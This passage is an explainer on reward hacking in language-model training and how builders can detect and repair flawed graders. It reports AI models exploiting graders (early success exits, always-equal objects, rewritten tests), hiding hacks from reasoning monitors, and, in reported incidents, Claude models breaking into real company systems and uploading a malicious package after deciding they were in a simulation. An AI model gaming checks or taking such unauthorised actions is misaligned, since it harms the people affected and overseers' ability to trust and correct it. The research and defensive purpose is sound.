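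A builder can still measure how far reward hacking spreads. One set of tests should offer the same hack in new tasks, another should offer different hacks, and a third should make a harmful action the easiest way to succeed. Ordinary conversations are also worth testing, but testing them alone isn't enough. As in the test for overconfidence, the comparison model should have trained on the same tasks with a better grader.

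### Models that discounted evidence of the real world

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

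Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test how it had reached that conclusion, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs of individual commands, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and calls this biased reasoning.

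In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In another, an internal research model concluded it was using a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised it wasn't.

Training may have encouraged the assumption that nothing was real. Many training environments are simulations, where a model's actions can't hurt anyone outside, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume this whenever they are unsure. In Hogarth's terms, this would be a systematic mismatch between the learning setting and the target setting.

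Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Most of these episodes came from a small group of computer tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable.

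Even so, Anthropic links the incidents to training feedback only tentatively, and it found no single cause. If rewards had been reinforcing biased reasoning, it should have become more common. But during Mythos 5's training, the share of episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late. This is evidence against strong reinforcement, but a habit shared by every rollout in a group can persist without it.

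A later experiment gives better evidence that different feedback could have reduced the problem. Anthropic had built training tasks that a model couldn't legitimately complete and that rewarded it only for stopping. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later trained another copy from the same midpoint of training with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new copy. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

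Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to escape their sandboxes more often than others. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, an Opus model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight other models did. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to hackable environments can lead to such attacks, but it doesn't establish what caused the incidents with Mythos 5. In its August post, Anthropic had proposed only that flawed environments were partly responsible for those incidents.

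Simulations are also an awkward way to test this habit. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results show that the models will act harmfully when they believe nothing is real, but they can't show how often the models would mistake a real environment for a simulated one in use.

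The same reasoning also misled a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation made them seem acceptable. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

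## Repairing the feedback

Catching a hack doesn't fix the flaw that rewarded it, and a monitor may miss the hack. The easiest repairs remove the flaw from the task or the grader, so a builder should try those first. If the flaw has to stay, other repairs can limit what the model learns from it.

No repair has been shown to work against every kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly every repair against only one kind. Seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models, and most of the models were small. The table is adapted from their comparison.

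| Repair | Errors it was tested on | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Check labels and tests | Wrong answer keys, leaky tests | Covers only what somebody checks |
| Protect the grader | Agents exploiting files and checks | Work on each environment; tested mostly on finished models |
| Use a stronger grader | Rejected right answers, fooled judges | More computing, often for small gains |
| Correct the update | Random and format-based errors | Needs the error rates |
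| Add a trusted grader | Plateaus and collapses | Accurate grading on 10% to 50% of steps |
| Harden a judge | Known tricks | One pairing of policy and judge |
| Penalise signs of hacking | Rewritten tests | Needs access to the model's internal activity |

### Repairing tasks, tests and answer keys

Zhu and Kang, who trained models on wrong reference answers, found that only rechecking the answers solved the problem. Even the answers they had meant to be wrong needed checking, because 16.4% were right. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected were correct. A builder could start by rechecking questions where the model keeps giving the same rejected answer, since either the model or the answer key must be wrong.

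Test suites also vary a lot in quality, so repairing a few of them can improve the feedback considerably. In Zhang's study of leaky tests, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives that the check before training had predicted. A language model can do some of this work cheaply. One automated loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60 in total, running each repair in an isolated container before accepting it. Running the repairs is essential because tests written by a model are often defective.

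Example solutions used for training before reinforcement learning need the same care. *Countdown-Code* (2026) first trained six models on examples, only 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true reward removed the hacking learned from them.

### Separating the policy from the grader

Many hacks depend on access that the task doesn't require. Wu and Tang, whose models learned to rewrite their own tests, point out that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than correcting its internal activity.

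Thaman measured how much such restrictions help. The protected version of the benchmark hid files the agent didn't need, locked the grader's files, checked each step and rejected badly formed output. Across the 13 models, hacking fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Locking the grader's files and tightening the output checks reduced hacking by 41.5% on their own, and hiding files reduced it by 36.9%. When the answer file o3 had copied was no longer there, o3 solved the task honestly. The models had already been trained, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from training in the protected version.

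The grader can also be vulnerable because it runs the model's code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained models with a common Python testing program that ran alongside each submission. The models could end the process with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a file that changed failures into passes. For auditing, the researchers built a stricter grader that blocked all three tricks by running each program in a separate process and comparing the returned values as text. But two Qwen models still got programs past it, many of them with the expected outputs copied into the code, so a builder should also keep the test cases hidden.

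### Why a more accurate grader may bring little gain

If the grader still makes mistakes, the builder can replace it or add a second one to check its decisions. The reported gains are often modest. A grader called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.8 points. TinyV uses a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A similar combination added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

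Part of the reason is that random errors mainly slow learning. If a better grader raises J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, from 0.90 to 0.98, the learning signal becomes only 9% stronger. Policies can also learn to avoid some false negatives, for example by putting the final answer in the format the checker expects. Fixing those errors only saves some training time.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can also be a poor guide to what happens in training. One grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. A second check can introduce new errors. TinyV reconsiders only rejected answers, so it can't remove false positives and may add some. Its developers did not report its false positive rate.

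A very poor grader is still worth replacing. In one set of experiments, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

When the errors are random and the builder knows both rates, arithmetic can remove their average effect. A backward correction replaces each reward r with

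(r − FPR) / J

which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With both error rates at 10%, a pass becomes 1.125 and a failure −0.125. With both at 40%, they become 3 and −2. The average is still correct, but individual errors now have a much larger effect, so the correction becomes noisy just when it is most needed.

It also has to come after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalising would undo any correction that only shifts and stretches them.

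A forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which the builder can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small second grader. When a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains with real graders: 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based checker in one study, and up to 6.7 points with reward models in another.

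Neither correction suits an answer key that contains the model's own mistakes. Suppose the model usually answers 12 when the right answer is 15, and the key also has 12. The grader will always reward 12 and reject 15. A correction based on the average error rate can change the size of those rewards, but 12 will still earn more than 15. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the forward correction failed on such labels even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that a model can exploit.

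### Using a trusted grader on some steps

A careful grader may be too expensive to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough by using a fully accurate grader on some training steps and their faulty ones on the rest. With the accurate grader on one step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Runs that would have collapsed still did, slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse took the accurate grader on every second step.

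Whether training plateaus or collapses probably depends on the faulty steps between the accurate ones. In a plateau, the faulty grader ends up accepting everything, so its steps produce no update and the model learns only from the accurate steps. In a collapse, the faulty steps reward bad work until the model has little ability left to recover.

Suppose the trusted grader costs 20 times as much as the ordinary one. Using it on every tenth step makes grading 2.9 times as expensive overall, and using it on every second step makes it 10.5 times. A builder who expects a collapse may therefore do better to spend the money on removing the fault. If the true outcome is only known later, hindsight ratings could serve as the trusted grades.

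Models usually kept using the trigger despite this treatment. They learned to combine it with correct answers, and the faulty grader's false positive rate still rose to 100%. That may be harmless if the trigger is the word "Certainly". If the trigger itself causes damage, such as deleting a log file, the trusted grader has to penalise it directly.

### Hardening a judge and penalising shortcuts

A builder can also train a language model judge to resist the short strings that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for such strings and trained the judge to reject answers containing them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. Training the judge this way prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets.

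A fresh search still found strings that fooled the judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies hadn't found them during those runs, but a longer run or a stronger policy might. A builder should repeat the search after each round of hardening instead of testing the judge only on strings it has already seen.

Another option is to penalise rollouts that look like hacks. Wu and Tang did this with their measure of shortcuts in a model's internal activity, reducing the reward of any rollout that scored above its group's average. They applied the penalty before GRPO normalised the rewards, so that it would affect the comparison within the group. Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it could solve without hacking rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the same signal while the model wrote its answers left the hacking rate at 72.3%. The experiment covered only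 one hack, which locking the test file would have stopped.

### Permitting the hack during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the instructions. During training, the prompt permits or asks for the hack, and the developer removes that instruction afterwards. Two groups proposed this in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues used a short instruction that deliberately brought out an unwanted trait. Once the instruction was removed, their models showed the trait much less than models trained on the unmodified data.

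Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) also trained models with instructions that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests". In four settings, the models learned less of that behaviour without losing much of the wanted ability. Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training were also better at preventing models from learning it, so a developer can compare instructions before paying for a training run.

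Those experiments used supervised training on finished examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tried the method in reinforcement learning, where their models had become broadly misaligned after learning to hack. Models trained with an instruction that described hacking as acceptable still hacked but did not become broadly misaligned.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The model learned to hack nearly 100% of the time. When the prompt had called hacking "aligned behavior in this case", its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training, but the hacking itself also nearly disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction.

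There are two main explanations, and both may be partly right. The first is that text from pretraining probably links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a forbidden hack may push the model towards that whole pattern. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is only following instructions. The second, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes, is that the model learns to hack only when it sees an instruction that users will never give. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), some researchers attribute part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt, whatever it says.

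If the habit depends on the prompt, a similar prompt may bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after it was trained on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well on the standard test but became misaligned under several other system prompts, including a harmless one about matching the tone of a post. A developer should therefore test an inoculated model with many different prompts.

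Inoculation has also given inconsistent protection in reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 23% to 45% of cases across four test conditions, compared with 49.8% for an unprotected model under its training prompt. The paper suggests that supervised examples teach a behaviour directly, whereas reinforcement learning gives much sparser feedback. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

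Teaching the same message in advance doesn't seem to work either. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model's answers then favoured hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

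### What happens when the prompt forbids hacking

The opposite approach is to tell the model not to hack. Hu and colleagues compared five instructions on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Every prompt described the three known tricks, and only the attitude towards them differed. All the models learned to hack under all five instructions. Forbidding hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly, but also affected how openly some of the models reasoned. The table shows the percentage of hacks that a model acknowledged in its reasoning.

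| Instruction | Qwen 14B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please hack | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| Hacking is okay | 99 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| No comment | 2 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| Don't hack | 1 | 0 | 4 | 89 |
| Only misaligned AIs hack | 1 | 2 | 59 | 90 |

When the prompt forbade hacking, the smaller Qwen model sometimes described a trick as a way to prevent cheating. It could still identify the same trick as a hack when asked directly. So a monitor that reads the model's reasoning can become less useful if the prompt forbids hacking while the reward still favours it.

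The study also showed that hacks can spread between models. The researchers gave other models ten programs as examples of work that had passed, all written by a Qwen model that had learned to hack. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 85% of its own programs, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The Qwen model had trained without any of the five instructions, so the result doesn't show whether inoculation would stop the spread. But even a permitted hack could cause trouble if other models can copy the code.

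Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The technique makes most sense as protection against flaws that a developer hasn't found. It doesn't make the model better at the task, because the reward for the hack remains. Jose and Stastny note that it can also make hacking start sooner.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model writes Python functions for 200 tasks, and the grader runs the tests in the same process as the model's code. Before training, the builder samples five programs per task and checks all 1,000 with a slower, more careful grader, which finds 300 right and 700 wrong. The ordinary grader rejects 6 of the right programs and accepts 28 (4%) of the wrong ones. All 28 end the process with a success code before the tests run.

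| Check | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | FPR 4%, FNR 2%, J 0.94 | Very little harm, if the errors were random |
| Wrong programs among those accepted | 28 of 322, or 8.7% | A moderate problem |
| Reading the 28 programs | All exit early | One trick that works on any task |
| Frequency before training | 2.8% of rollouts, all wrong | Could fade, as rare triggers of this kind often did |
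| The 50 hardest tasks | 24 early exits and 6 right programs accepted | 80% of the reward on these tasks goes to the trick |
| Stated confidence | 70% on average, with 30% accuracy | Overconfidence that existed before training |

The fifth check is the most worrying because an early exit will often be the only success in its group on a hard task, which gives it a large advantage. Once the model has learned to exit early on hard tasks, it can do so on any task.

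The builder should run each program in a separate process and count a missing result as a failure. Correcting the update wouldn't help, because every early exit would still get a higher reward than an honest attempt that fails. Nor would adding more tests, because the program exits before they run. On the same 1,000 programs, the new grader rejects all 28 that exit early. It also rejects 9 correct programs instead of 6, because three print their answer instead of returning it. A clearer instruction in the task fixes this.

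The builder also replaces the 50 hardest tasks with ones the model can sometimes solve, because Wu and Tang's models returned to hacking when honest rewards were scarce. To find out what the repair achieved, the builder trains one set of models with each grader on the same new tasks, using several random seeds. These are the average results on a separate set of tasks, again invented:

| After 300 steps | Old grader | New grader |
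|---|---|---|
| Passes the grader used in training | 88% | 57% |
| Passes the careful grader | 35% | 54% |
| Exits early | 52% | 0% |
| Average stated confidence | 90% | 88% |

The training pass rate is much lower with the new grader, but the programs are better. Average confidence rose by about the same amount with both graders, so the early exits caused little of that increase. The model was overconfident by 55 points with the old grader and by 34 with the new one, mainly because the early exits led it to solve fewer tasks. The builder could now add a reward for calibrated confidence. With the old grader, such a reward would have taught the model to be confident in its early exits.

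The new grader still accepts 3 points more than the careful one, so the builder reads the extra programs and finds expected outputs copied into the code. The test cases must have been visible, so the builder hides them next. The builder then measures both error rates again on programs written by the trained model, and tests whether the model trained with the old grader also looks for tricks in other environments.
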